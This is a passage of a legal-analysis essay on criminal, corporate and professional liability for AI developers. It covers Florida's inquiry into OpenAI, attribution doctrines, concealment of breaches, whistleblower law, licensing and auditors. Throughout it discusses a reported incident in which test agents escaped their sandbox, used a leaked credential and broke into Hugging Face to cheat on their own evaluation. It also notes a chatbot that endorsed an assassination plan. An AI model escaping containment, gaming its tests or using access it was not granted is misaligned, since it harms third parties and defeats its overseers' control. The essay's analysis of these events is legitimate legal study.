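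The offence considered in Rush's case was seaman's manslaughter, a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison. Courts have held that it requires only ordinary negligence, a much lower standard than for most homicide offences. Rush's refusal to certify the vessel wasn't a crime by itself, but it helped to show that he had been careless. A developer that ignored its own monitoring and rejected outside audits might look just as bad to a jury, but no comparable offence of ordinary negligence covers AI testing.

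### Florida's criminal inquiry into OpenAI

The only known criminal investigation of a frontier developer over deaths is in Florida. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded at least five at Florida State University. A year later Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal inquiry into OpenAI, after prosecutors reviewed the chat logs of the accused, Phoenix Ikner. Uthmeier said Ikner had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when to go to campus to find more people, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

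Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's legal theory is that OpenAI may be an accomplice. Under Florida law, someone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as saying that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder".

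OpenAI denies responsibility. A spokesperson said ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find on the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal. The company had also volunteered information to the police, according to *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026).

The accomplice theory looks weak. As Just Security explains, an accomplice must normally want the crime to succeed, and knowing that some customers are criminals isn't enough. Federal prosecutors charged FedEx over shipments for illegal online pharmacies but dropped the case four days into the trial. They had more success against managers of the website Backpage, who had edited prostitution advertisements to help customers avoid detection. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI tailored ChatGPT to help murderers.

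A chatbot can't supply the missing intention either. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of an English royal residence with a crossbow in 2021. When Chail told a chatbot he planned to assassinate the Queen, it replied "That's very wise." Krook thinks a human who said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but the law treats a chatbot as software, which can't have a guilty mind.

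A Florida law might fit better. It makes exposing someone to injury through "culpable negligence" a minor offence, even if the defendant had no wish to help a killer. Prosecutors would still have to prove extreme carelessness, and the maximum sentence is only 60 days in jail. If they charged manslaughter instead, OpenAI would argue that the gunman's decision, not its product, caused the deaths.

The subpoenas suggest that prosecutors want to know what OpenAI's managers knew. Prosecutors requested organisation charts, lists of employees, and policies on user threats and on reporting possible crimes. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) describes the subpoenas as covering how OpenAI trains its language model, but the state's own list includes "internal training materials", which more likely means instructions for staff.

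The inquiry was still under way on 8 September 2026, when Uthmeier said he would push for new penalties (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). He wants to make companies criminally liable when their chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests he doubts existing law is enough, though he may simply want clearer law. No charges against OpenAI had been reported by early December. Ikner's trial won't start until June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*).

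Florida is also suing OpenAI in a civil case, where it now asks the court to halt development of new models. The criminal inquiry, by contrast, concerns a released chatbot's responses to a user, so even a conviction would not establish that unsafely training or testing a dangerous model is a crime.

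## Attributing an offence to a company, an executive or an engineer

Only people can have a guilty mind, so before a court can convict a company, it must decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. Lawyers call this attribution. One question for OpenAI is whether, when it resumed testing on 7 July, it "knew" what its incident responders had learned on 27 June about the agents' message board.

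### How a company becomes guilty

Under US federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that any employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule, respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), applies even if the employee disobeyed instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a Hilton purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. His managers had told him not to take part in the boycott, but an appeals court upheld the company's conviction.

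Many states are less strict. In Pennsylvania, a company usually commits an offence like risking a catastrophe only if its board or a "high managerial agent" commits, authorises or recklessly tolerates it. A junior engineer's recklessness wouldn't be enough to make the company guilty, but the company might be guilty if a vice president heard about it and did nothing.

English courts traditionally attributed offences to a company only through the few people who were its "directing mind and will". In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against its operator failed because prosecutors couldn't show that anyone senior enough had been personally reckless.

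Parliament relaxed this rule in 2023 for economic crimes such as fraud. A company is now guilty of those crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within their authority. The government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill included a clause extending this test to all offences, and Slabe describes the test as the general English position. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business. The head of safety testing at a frontier lab could well qualify, but an on-call engineer almost certainly wouldn't.

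OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the message board. That would be a fairly good defence for the company in England, but a much weaker one under US federal law. There, one employee who saw the danger and let the tests continue could be enough to make the company liable, if a federal offence covered the conduct.

### Adding up what employees knew

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. Suppose one team at a lab knows that test agents can reach the internet, another knows that the next test involves attacking hospital software, and a manager who knows neither fact approves the test.

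Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court combines what different employees knew and attributes it to the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank hadn't filed the reports the law required. The judge told jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. An appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff. It also relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties.

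Other courts have objected that adding up innocent people's knowledge can produce a guilty mind that nobody had. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove knowledge this way under the False Claims Act. English courts have also refused to combine several people's faults into one guilty mind for manslaughter.

The doctrine seems fair when an offence only requires the company to know a fact, because otherwise the company could avoid liability by keeping its teams apart. It is much harder to justify for recklessness, since the manager who approved the hospital test never noticed the danger and so couldn't have consciously disregarded it. Failing to pass on the warnings looks more like negligence.

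### When no human did the forbidden act

Combining different employees' knowledge doesn't help prosecutors if no employee did the forbidden act. Slabe points out that both the American and the English rules require a human with a guilty mind, and that an AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, warned in a 2019 post for Oxford Law Blogs that automation would "increasingly immunize corporations" if the law continued to equate corporate misconduct with employee misconduct. His paper *Employed Algorithms* proposes treating an algorithm as an employee if a company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for criminal or civil harm the algorithm caused, as if a human employee had caused it. His reason, given in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, is that companies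 are in the best position to correct their algorithms, just as they are with their staff.

OpenAI's test agents probably meet both conditions, since OpenAI built them, gave them their task and wanted the results. OpenAI could object that it lost control of them when they escaped. But the Hilton case shows that a company can still be liable for an employee who disobeys instructions, and a rule that excused escapes would benefit the labs with the worst containment.

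The requirement that the act benefit the company is a more serious problem. The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on OpenAI's own test, which made the results less useful to OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that the agents weren't acting for its benefit, just as a company could if a human employee had done the same thing.

Diamantis's proposal also has to establish a state of mind. In the abstract of *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), reprinted by The Living Library, he argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information on their servers and "intend" their automated systems' decisions. OpenAI would then have known that an agent considered its use of a leaked credential "arguably unauthorized" as soon as the agent wrote this down, although apparently no human read it in time. One problem is that labs store far more text than anyone can read. Another is that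 a lab that kept complete logs would "know" more than one that deleted them, which would give labs a reason to keep less evidence.

According to a review on Jotwell, he also proposes inferring a company's state of mind from its acts and the surrounding circumstances, as courts do with people. Slabe objects that prosecutors would need to prove a pattern of harmful conduct, which could be difficult and expensive.

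Slabe also objects that respondeat superior ignores how good a company's safeguards are, so a lab that took every known precaution would be as guilty as one that took none. Federal law already treats companies this way when their employees commit crimes, but prosecutors can decline to charge a company that tried hard to prevent the crime. Slabe's objection is strong against criminal convictions but much weaker against damages, because careful employers already pay for their employees' wrongs. Diamantis's proposal therefore looks better as a rule of civil liability. No court appears to have adopted it, and Slabe would prefer a new offence of failing to prevent harm.

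### Responsible corporate officers

Executives can be guilty of some federal crimes without taking part in them or knowing about them. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a drug-repackaging company that had shipped mislabelled or substandard drugs, although prosecutors hadn't shown that he knew about the shipments. The Court held that the crime extended to anyone with a "responsible share" in the transaction.

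*United States v. Park* (1975) clarified the rule. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and signs of them again a few months later. Park said he had delegated the problem to subordinates he trusted. He was convicted and fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so.

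In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two executives of an egg company whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had found no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

If an executive presents evidence in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not. A court would probably not be persuaded by an AI executive who said that nobody knows how to control these models reliably, because he could still have sealed the network or cancelled the test.

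But the doctrine only determines who is liable for an existing offence. Dotterweich and Park had broken the federal food and drug law, which makes it a crime to ship adulterated products even if nobody meant to. Courts call such laws public-welfare statutes and justify their harshness partly on the ground that consumers can't inspect a drug factory or food warehouse themselves.

That reasoning fits AI testing well, because Hugging Face couldn't inspect OpenAI's sandboxes either. However, no federal statute makes it a crime to run a badly isolated test, and federal hacking law generally requires intentional access. A prosecutor would therefore have no offence with which to charge a lab's chief executive as a responsible officer.

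### Florida's claim against Sam Altman

Civil law makes it easier to hold an executive responsible for a deceptive statement, but being in charge of the company isn't always enough. In cases brought by the FTC, courts have generally asked whether the executive took part in the deception or had authority to control it. Before ordering an executive to pay, courts have also required that the executive knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth or deliberately avoided learning it. A Florida appeal court held in 2008 that an individual can be liable under the state's consumer protection law only if they participated directly in the conduct.

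Florida wrote its case against Altman to meet this kind of test. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features went into production. It also blames him for rushing the launch of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in 2024. OpenAI allegedly moved the launch to the day before a competing release from Google and replaced months of safety tests with a one-week evaluation. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly "personally overruled them".

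Florida accuses the defendants of falsely representing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety tests. This is probably the strongest part of the claim against Altman personally, because someone who cut the tests short would know whether that was true. The state still needs a specific public claim about testing that Altman made or approved. The complaint attributes to him the claim that GPT-5 is like having "a team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", but that is closer to a boast about the product's abilities.

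Other allegations are less relevant to consumers. According to the complaint, Altman told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved certain GPT-4 features, when the panel had not approved all of them. That statement would not have misled customers, but it could help show what he knew about the company's safety reviews. Many of these allegations also come from press reports, so the state would need witnesses or documents to prove them.

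To get civil penalties, Florida only has to show that the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was deceptive. Altman has described himself in court as "an honest and trustworthy business person". OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company would work with Florida on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

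Altman lives in California, so he may also dispute the Florida court's power over him. *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that two founders of an AI company raised that objection after a private plaintiff sued them in Florida over a chatbot. The state argues that the court has power over Altman because he personally directed conduct that affected Floridians.

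### The engineer, the manager and the person who signs

Employees are responsible for their own crimes, and following a manager's orders is generally no defence. But suppose an engineer switches off an automatic monitor before a test, a manager approves the change, and a safety lead signs a report saying that the company monitored the test continuously. Each person's criminal liability would depend on what they knew.

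If the engineer honestly believed the network was sealed, she probably committed no crime. If she knew agents had escaped the week before and could reach a hospital's systems, she might be guilty of reckless endangerment in a state that has the offence, though probably not of a federal hacking crime.

The manager is in a worse position if the engineer warned him about the earlier escape, because he knew of the danger and had the power to delay the test. If she told him only that the monitor was slowing the test, she may be more culpable than he is.

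The safety lead is furthest from the agents but could be the easiest to convict. If she knew that the monitor was off and that the report was for a federal agency, signing it was a crime even if nothing went wrong in the test. If the report was for investors, she might be liable even if someone else wrote the false sentence. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a banker who knowingly emailed investors false statements supplied by his boss could be liable for securities fraud.

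A victim could sue the company, the executive or the engineer for negligence, but would usually prefer to sue the company because it has more money. California also generally requires employers to cover employees' losses from following instructions, even unlawful ones, unless the employees believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful.

Prosecutors sometimes charge the person nearest the accident. The backup driver in the fatal Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

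### Joseph Sullivan and the hidden breach

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, received three years of probation for hiding a security breach (Dissent, 2025, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*).

The FTC was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach when Sullivan joined the company. He testified to the agency about Uber's data security. In autumn 2016 hackers broke in again by almost the same method and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan and his team paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research under Uber's programme of rewards for reporting security flaws. Nobody told the FTC about the hack, and Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that the data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that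 some of it wasn't.

A jury convicted Joseph Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowingly concealing someone else's felony. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld both convictions in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, an opinion by Judge M. Margaret McKeown (2025). Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The court didn't decide whether the lack of a personal duty mattered, because Uber had one and the jury must have found that Sullivan deliberately caused Uber to break it.

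To convict Sullivan of obstruction, which carries up to five years in prison, prosecutors only had to show that a federal proceeding was pending, that he knew about it and that he corruptly tried to impede it. They did not have to prove that he caused the breach or that his security had been careless. Hiding an AI incident can therefore be easier to punish than causing it. A sandbox escape may be an accident that nobody understood at the time, but someone who removes it from a report usually understood enough to want to hide it.

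Obstruction of this kind requires a pending proceeding, so someone who hid an escape in May 2026, before the FTC opened its inquiry into AI companies, might not have committed it. Now that the FTC has publicly confirmed the inquiry, staff at the companies under investigation would have trouble claiming they didn't know about it.

Misprision is much less useful against AI developers, because if an agent breaks into a server and no human intended it, there may be no felony to conceal. Uber's hackers, by contrast, were people who had committed a felony under the hacking law, and one of them pleaded guilty.

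The court also rejected Sullivan's argument that the agreement had made the hackers' access lawful afterwards, because the test was whether they had permission when they got in. By the same reasoning, Hugging Face's later partnership with OpenAI didn't authorise the agents' earlier access.

### Messages, subpoenas and whistleblowers

Sullivan's team supplied much of the evidence against him. As McKeown recounts, they knew that he had recently testified on this subject, and one of them wrote in a message that the breach would "play very badly" after what Uber had told the FTC. Messages like these show what someone knew and when, whereas an alert in a database shows only that the information was available. According to Walker and Lotz, Florida's injunction motion cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model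 behaviour, most of them not known to have caused harm. An executive could plausibly have missed any one of those incidents, but not if she answered a colleague's email describing it.

Investigators can get such messages by subpoena. A company can't refuse by claiming the right against self-incrimination, because in the United States that right belongs only to individuals. It can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, so labs have a reason to let lawyers run their incident reviews. But a lawyer's involvement doesn't always protect a report. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a breach, even though the bank's lawyers had requested the report, because the bank would have needed a similar one anyway.

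Evidence from one lawsuit can also help in another. Florida's complaint quotes a deposition by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the private diary of its president, Greg Brockman, which became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Brockman asked himself in the diary, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" That might suggest a motive for cutting corners, but it is not evidence that he knew of a particular danger.

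Whistleblowers can tell investigators which messages to ask for. A written warning to a named executive is especially useful, because an executive who has read it can't easily deny being aware of the risk. The law usually protects employees who report illegal conduct. Protection is less certain when the conduct is dangerous but legal, as much unsafe training may be.

In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) urged California to protect such reports even when the company has broken neither the law nor its own policies. They argued that making protection depend on a breach of company policy would give companies a reason to adopt weaker policies. They cited existing laws that base protection on the danger instead. Federal railway law protects workers who report a hazardous safety condition in good faith, and Illinois law protects employees who believe in good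 faith that an activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety.

SB 53 adopted part of this idea. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. But it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who overheard that test agents had escaped wouldn't be protected.

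The danger must also be catastrophic in the statute's narrow sense. A safety engineer who warned that agents might break into a company like Hugging Face could lack protection if the likely damage were a few million dollars. She would be safer if she reasonably believed that the test violated the lab's published framework, because breaching the framework would violate SB 53. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper.

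## Professional liability of AI developers and auditors

AI development is not a profession in the legal sense, so no licensing board can bar a careless developer from the field. A doctor who endangers patients can lose the right to practise, even if nobody has sued him and he has committed no crime. An engineer who runs a dangerous test at an AI lab may lose her job, but she can do the same work at another lab the following week.

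### What makes an occupation a profession

American courts have usually decided whether an occupation is a profession by going through a list of traits. In *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), a dispute over the failed delivery of a billing and accounting system, the federal court looked for long formal training, a licence, a code of ethics stricter than the standards of the marketplace, discipline for breaking that code, and a duty to put social responsibility before money. It concluded that computer consultants weren't professionals.

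Four marks matter most for controlling dangerous work, and AI development has none of them in full.

| Mark | Medicine | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Every doctor needs one | Nobody needs one |
| Reserved tasks | Only licensed people may operate on patients | Anyone may train or test a model |
| Enforceable code | Binds every doctor | Binds only people who choose to join a society |
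| Power to strike off | A board can end a career | A society can end a membership |

### Malpractice and deference to custom

Malpractice is professional negligence, judged by the standard of a competent member of the profession. Choi (2020), in *Software as a Profession*, argues that it is neither stricter nor more lenient than ordinary negligence. The main difference is who sets the standard. In an ordinary case, a court can decide that a whole industry is careless, as Judge Hand did with tugboats that lacked radios. In a malpractice case, the jury has to accept the profession's customs and decide only whether the defendant departed from them. The defendant can even follow a respectable minority school of thought.

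This rule might have helped OpenAI in a case over the July break-in. Anthropic and Meta had similar intrusions, so OpenAI could have called experts to testify that other leading labs isolated their tests in much the same way. The experts might have disagreed, since OpenAI's products automatically reviewed agents' actions and the tests did not. But the plaintiff couldn't have asked the jury to condemn the custom itself.

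Malpractice law also often lets clients recover purely financial losses from a professional, and it generally prevents the professional from using a contract to escape liability.

American courts have almost always refused to apply the malpractice standard to programmers. In 1979, a federal court in New Jersey declined to create a tort of "computer malpractice" because it didn't think technical complexity alone justified greater liability. In *Superior Edge v. Monsanto* (2014), a federal court in Minnesota also refused to apply the standard, partly because states don't license programmers. *Computer Malpractice* (Kaner, 1996) counted between one and five successful malpractice suits in the United States, depending on what qualified as one.

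One exception is *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), in which an appeals court upheld a verdict that held the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to a professional standard in helping a client buy a computer system. The case may be relevant to accounting firms that start auditing AI developers.

Choi thinks that courts are using the wrong test. Doctors and lawyers came under malpractice law when many of them had little training and their ethical rules were unsettled, so licences and codes can't be what justifies it. He would apply the malpractice standard when three conditions hold:

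- practitioners have to rely on judgement because the science is uncertain;
- bad outcomes happen even when the work is competent;
- society needs the service anyway.

Choi argued in 2020 that software developers meet all three. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) was less sure that the people who train AI models do. They make some important choices by "folk wisdom", and even competent work sometimes causes harm. But he expected AI work to be easier to standardise than ordinary software, and he wasn't convinced that society depended on AI yet. For the near term he preferred strict liability. He compared AI to early aviation, which the American Law Institute classed as ultrahazardous in 1938, when aircraft were hard to control and few people relied on them. A reviewer on Jotwell agreed with him about the near term.

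People rely on AI much more now than they did in 2024, so the third condition is easier to meet for released models. It is still hard to meet for tests of an unreleased prototype, because nobody outside the lab depends on the prototype. The condition about judgement also fits only part of the work, such as deciding how to retrain a model that sometimes deceives its users, where the science is immature. Closing a known route to the internet takes no such judgement, and I see no good reason for a jury to defer to industry custom on it.

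### What the ACM and IEEE codes require

The two main codes come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which claims over 100,000 members, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which claimed more than 420,000 in 2020. ACM calls its 2018 code "a contract among ourselves as professionals", and members agree to follow it, according to Communications of the ACM.

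The ACM code requires "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce risks in machine learning systems. It also makes members responsible for giving employers and the public objective, credible evaluations (*ACM’s Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals*). If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members must keep reassessing them as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. This last rule concerns only deployment, so it has the same gap as product safety law.

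IEEE members promise to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment. An IEEE member who saw OpenAI's agents reach the internet in May could have read this as a duty to warn someone. But the code doesn't specify whom to warn, and a lab's employment contracts probably require confidentiality.

Both organisations can discipline members, and IEEE runs an anonymous line for reporting violations, according to IEEE's *Ethical Guidelines & Policies*. The most serious penalty is expulsion, after which an engineer loses some reputation but can keep working. Engineers who never joined face no penalty from either organisation.

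The codes may not influence members much either. Choi cites a 2018 experiment in which Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave students and professional developers ethical dilemmas and found no evidence that the ACM code changed their decisions. The experiment is only weak evidence about real workplaces, where an engineer could use the code to justify refusing an order.

A court can treat a code as evidence of due care, but the code doesn't settle the question. In *Hizey v. Carpenter* (1992), Washington's Supreme Court held that lawyers' ethics rules don't set the standard for civil liability, although an expert witness may base an opinion on a breach of those rules. Choi thinks codes would matter much more under the malpractice standard, where they could help prove the profession's customs. They could do that only if practitioners actually followed them. The code would also have to be fairly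 precise, since almost any lab could find an expert to testify that its care was "extraordinary".

### The failed licensing exam, and Canada's engineers

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) offered a national licensing exam for American software engineers from 2013 until April 2019. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that several engineering bodies and the Texas licensing board developed it. Only 81 people took the exam in its first five sittings.

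IEEE-USA partly blames a general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first and that many competent software engineers hadn't studied for. The exam was surely an obstacle, but it probably mattered more that software engineers didn't need the licence. They can still get one through the computer engineering exam, though hardly any employer requires it.

Canada's provinces go further and generally reserve the title "engineer" for people they have licensed. In 2023, however, an Alberta court refused to stop the technology company Jobber from calling unlicensed employees "software engineers", and the province then changed its law to allow the title. American states have less freedom to restrict the word. Oregon fined Mats Järlström $500 for calling himself an engineer while criticizing traffic-light timing. In 2018 a federal court held that he had a constitutional right to use the title.

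Protecting the title "engineer" does very little to prevent unsafe training, because a lab can call its staff "researchers". Canadian provinces also restrict the practice of engineering. That could matter more if a regulator decided that training a dangerous model was engineering, but no regulator appears to have done so.

### Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

*AI's Hippocratic Oath*, by law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025), proposes making AI engineering a full profession, in which engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. A federal board of experts and lay members would decide who qualifies and set technical and ethical standards. It could fine engineers, restrict what they work on, or suspend or revoke their licences. People harmed by careless work could sue for malpractice. A witness mentioned the idea at a Senate hearing, according to Fordham University's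 *Fordham professor Chinmayi Sharma imagines a Hippocratic oath for AI*, but no state or country appears to have adopted it.

Sharma's best example of what a licence might prevent comes from the early months of COVID-19, when developers built hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the disease, some within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and judged none ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. Under her system, those errors could be malpractice.

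She also wants someone to take responsibility for an entire large project. In 1981 two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people, after an engineer approved an unsafe design change. He argued that each engineer answered only for their own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee held instead that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Missouri revoked two engineers' licences, although prosecutors brought no charges. A similar rule for AI would make it much harder for the person who approves a test to blame the team that built the sandbox.

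Sharma's proposal has a serious gap in its coverage of unsafe training. She would exempt research labs from the licence because they aren't building systems for the public, and she compares them to doctors doing laboratory research. OpenAI's July prototype would probably be exempt too. She also leaves it to the board to decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. The medical comparison isn't very reassuring, because researchers generally need an ethics committee's approval before trying a drug on people, and an escaped agent can affect people who never agreed to the experiment.

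Critics of licensing would raise other objections:

- **There is no agreed standard of practice.** Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a profession can still forbid the worst conduct. She points to psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts spent six years producing. This is a good answer for containment, where a board could write clear rules fairly soon. It is weaker for alignment, because experts don't agree on what would make a very capable model safe.
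- **Licences keep people out.** American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, which is hard to explain as consumer protection. Sharma would have antitrust authorities watch the board, and limit how many of its members are practising engineers. The objection has less force against a licence covering only frontier models, since few companies can afford to train one anyway.
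- **Boards protect their own.** Sharma concedes that state medical boards lack the money and staff to monitor doctors properly. She suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the FTC.
- **Employers control the work.** A hospital can't order a doctor to see so many patients that the care becomes negligent, and Sharma thinks that a licensed engineer could refuse a reckless test on the same grounds.

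I find the objection about employers the most worrying. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in cold weather. The company's head of engineering changed his recommendation after a senior executive told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The shuttle broke up the next day, killing seven people. A licence gives an engineer a reason to refuse, but it can't make her resist that kind of pressure. A law barring labs from starting a dangerous run without a licensed engineer's signature would help more, because managers couldn't then ignore her.

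Choi thinks that courts shouldn't require a licence before they apply the malpractice standard, whereas Sharma predicts that they will. The cases so far support Sharma's prediction, even if Choi has the better theory.

### Who near a training run can already lose a licence

A lawyer who helps a lab lie to the FTC risks disbarment as well as prosecution. If she learns that a test is dangerous but legal, whether she can reveal it depends partly on her state's rules. The American Bar Association's model rules let lawyers reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. California's rule covers only criminal acts likely to cause such harm. Because most unsafe training isn't a crime, a lawyer at a San Francisco lab might lose her licence for warning the public about it. She can still warn the company's executives and board, and is sometimes required to.

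State boards license certified public accountants, and federal regulators can bar them from auditing listed companies. But the accountants who audit a developer's financial statements don't check its sandboxes. At most, they have to ask whether those statements properly reflect lawsuits and other losses from an incident.

**Engineers.** Someone who designs a data centre's structure or power supply may need a licence, and can lose it for careless work. Many American states exempt engineers who work only for their employer from needing a licence, so most of a lab's technical staff would not need one even if their work counted as engineering. In Britain, anyone can work as a software engineer without a licence. Some software specialists hold the protected title "Chartered Engineer", but they can keep doing the same job if they lose it for misconduct.

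### The auditor who doesn't test

Independent auditors will probably be the most exposed to professional claims. According to Akerman, the Illinois law requires annual audits from 2028, carried out by auditors who have demonstrated competence in frontier AI safety and who follow generally accepted auditing standards. The lead auditor must sign a certification, and the developer must send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. But there is no recognised licence for AI safety auditors. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google and Amazon, complained that developers would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors".

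Suppose a lab promises in its framework that its test machines have no route to the internet. The auditor reads the framework, interviews three managers and certifies that the lab substantially complied. He never checks the network settings, where he would have found an open route in ten minutes. He sends the report to a bank deciding whether to lend the lab $200 million. Six weeks later, agents escape through the open route. They break into a cloud company, which spends $5 million on repairs, and shut down a hospital's computers, which injures a patient. The lab then can't repay its loan.

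The auditor was almost certainly careless, but that doesn't mean that everyone who lost something can sue him.

| Who wants to sue | Main difficulty | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | It should have known about its own network, and the contract may cap damages | Fair |
| The bank | It must show that the report was meant to influence it | Good |
| The cloud company | It never relied on the report, and its loss is purely financial | Poor |
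| The injured patient | She must show that the audit contributed to the escape | Fair |
| Investors who bought the lab's shares | The auditor didn't write the report for them | Poor, unless a prospectus names him as an expert with his consent |

Some states still limit malpractice suits over financial losses by people who had no contract with the professional, so Sharma is too optimistic in writing that courts have stopped requiring one. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors in a failed computer company sued its auditor, and California's Supreme Court held that generally only the client can sue an auditor for negligence. However, people whom the auditor meant to influence can sue over a careless misstatement, which would help the bank. Illinois similarly requires an outsider suing a licensed accountant to show that the accountant knew the client's main purpose was to benefit or influence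 that outsider.

The cloud company could argue that a legally required audit exists to protect the public. Courts sometimes extend liability when someone has a public duty to provide information, but usually only to people who relied on that information.

The patient doesn't need to have read the audit report, because the rules are more generous to claimants with physical injuries. She could argue that the lab itself relied on the audit and would have closed the route if the auditor had found it. The auditor's best reply is that the lab already knew about the route and would have done nothing.

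An auditor who wrote "we inspected the network settings" when he hadn't would be lying, so he could be liable for fraud to a wider group of people who relied on the statement. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the accounts of a rubber importer that was actually insolvent. New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim because it feared that auditors would owe unlimited sums to "an indeterminate class". But it let the fraud claim go to a jury, because the accountants might have claimed knowledge they didn't have.

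Product certifiers have faced similar claims. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. A California appeal court let her sue the publisher, which had allegedly never tested the shoes properly. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, without discovering that PIP was filling the implants with cheap industrial silicone. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that such a certifier has no general duty to test the products, but must act on signs that something is wrong. In 2021 a French appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent.

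An auditor can reduce the risk of liability by stating exactly what the audit didn't examine. METR's investigators, for example, had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so nobody could reasonably rely on their report for an assessment of them. Illinois auditors will be less able to limit their reports this way, because the law requires a conclusion about compliance. Audit reports under the White House accord go to the company's board, so outsiders would find it very hard to show that they relied on one.

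The penalties in the Illinois law apply to developers. If the auditor in the example is a certified public accountant, the state can still suspend or revoke his licence even if nobody wins a lawsuit against him. If he is an AI researcher with no licence, he could sign another lab's certificate the following year if that lab could still call him competent.

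## Proposed offences for dangerous AI development

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Government rules from 2003 banned this but carried no criminal penalty, and China had no crime that specifically covered it. A court convicted him of a different offence, and China then enacted a new offence covering what he had done.

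### What carries over from the He Jiankui case

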